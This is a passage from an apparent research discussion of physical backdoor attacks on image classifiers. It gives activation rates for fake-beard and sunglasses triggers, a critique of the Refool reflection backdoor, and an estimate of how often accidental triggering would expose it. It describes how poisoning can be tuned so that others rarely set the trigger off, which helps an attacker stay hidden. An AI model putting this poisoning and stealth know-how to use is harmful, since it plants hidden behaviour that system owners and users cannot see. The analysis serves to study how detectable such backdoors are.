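| Fake beard | 98.7% | 12.5% | 50.8% |
| Sunglasses | 97.5% | 13.9% | 0.7% |

The team then changed the poisoning method to discourage activation by other people. This lowered the rates in the third column to 3.9% and 2.5% without reducing the attack's success, but it hardly changed the rates for similar objects. The difference between 50.8% and 0.7% is too wide to support a guess about reflections or moiré.

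Dao and colleagues argue that a physical backdoor has little value if it works for everyone, because innocent people would set it off and report the problem. Refool is this kind of backdoor, since its reflections are supposed to work on images of any class.

Liu and colleagues don't report in their main results how often real reflections activate the backdoor by accident, but their accuracy figures put an upper limit on how often ordinary pictures do. The backdoored network for Belgian road signs classified 99.51% of clean test images correctly, so it can have wrongly given the target label to at most 0.49% of them. That limit may not hold for pictures taken through glass, because the test set may contain very few of them.

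Even rare reflections could expose a backdoor. Suppose that 1% of a system's pictures contain a reflection and that the backdoor responds to 90% of these. About nine in every 1,000 pictures would set it off, and nearly all of them would get the same wrong label. An owner who checks errors class by class would have a good chance of noticing.

The attacker could reduce the risk of accidental triggering by training the network to respond only to a narrow set of reflections, but these are harder to reproduce with real glass, where brightness, focus and position all change. Moiré has the same trade-off. A detector that responds to all moiré will also miss strangers, but if it responds only to certain bands, it may detect the attacker once a single step shifts the bands.
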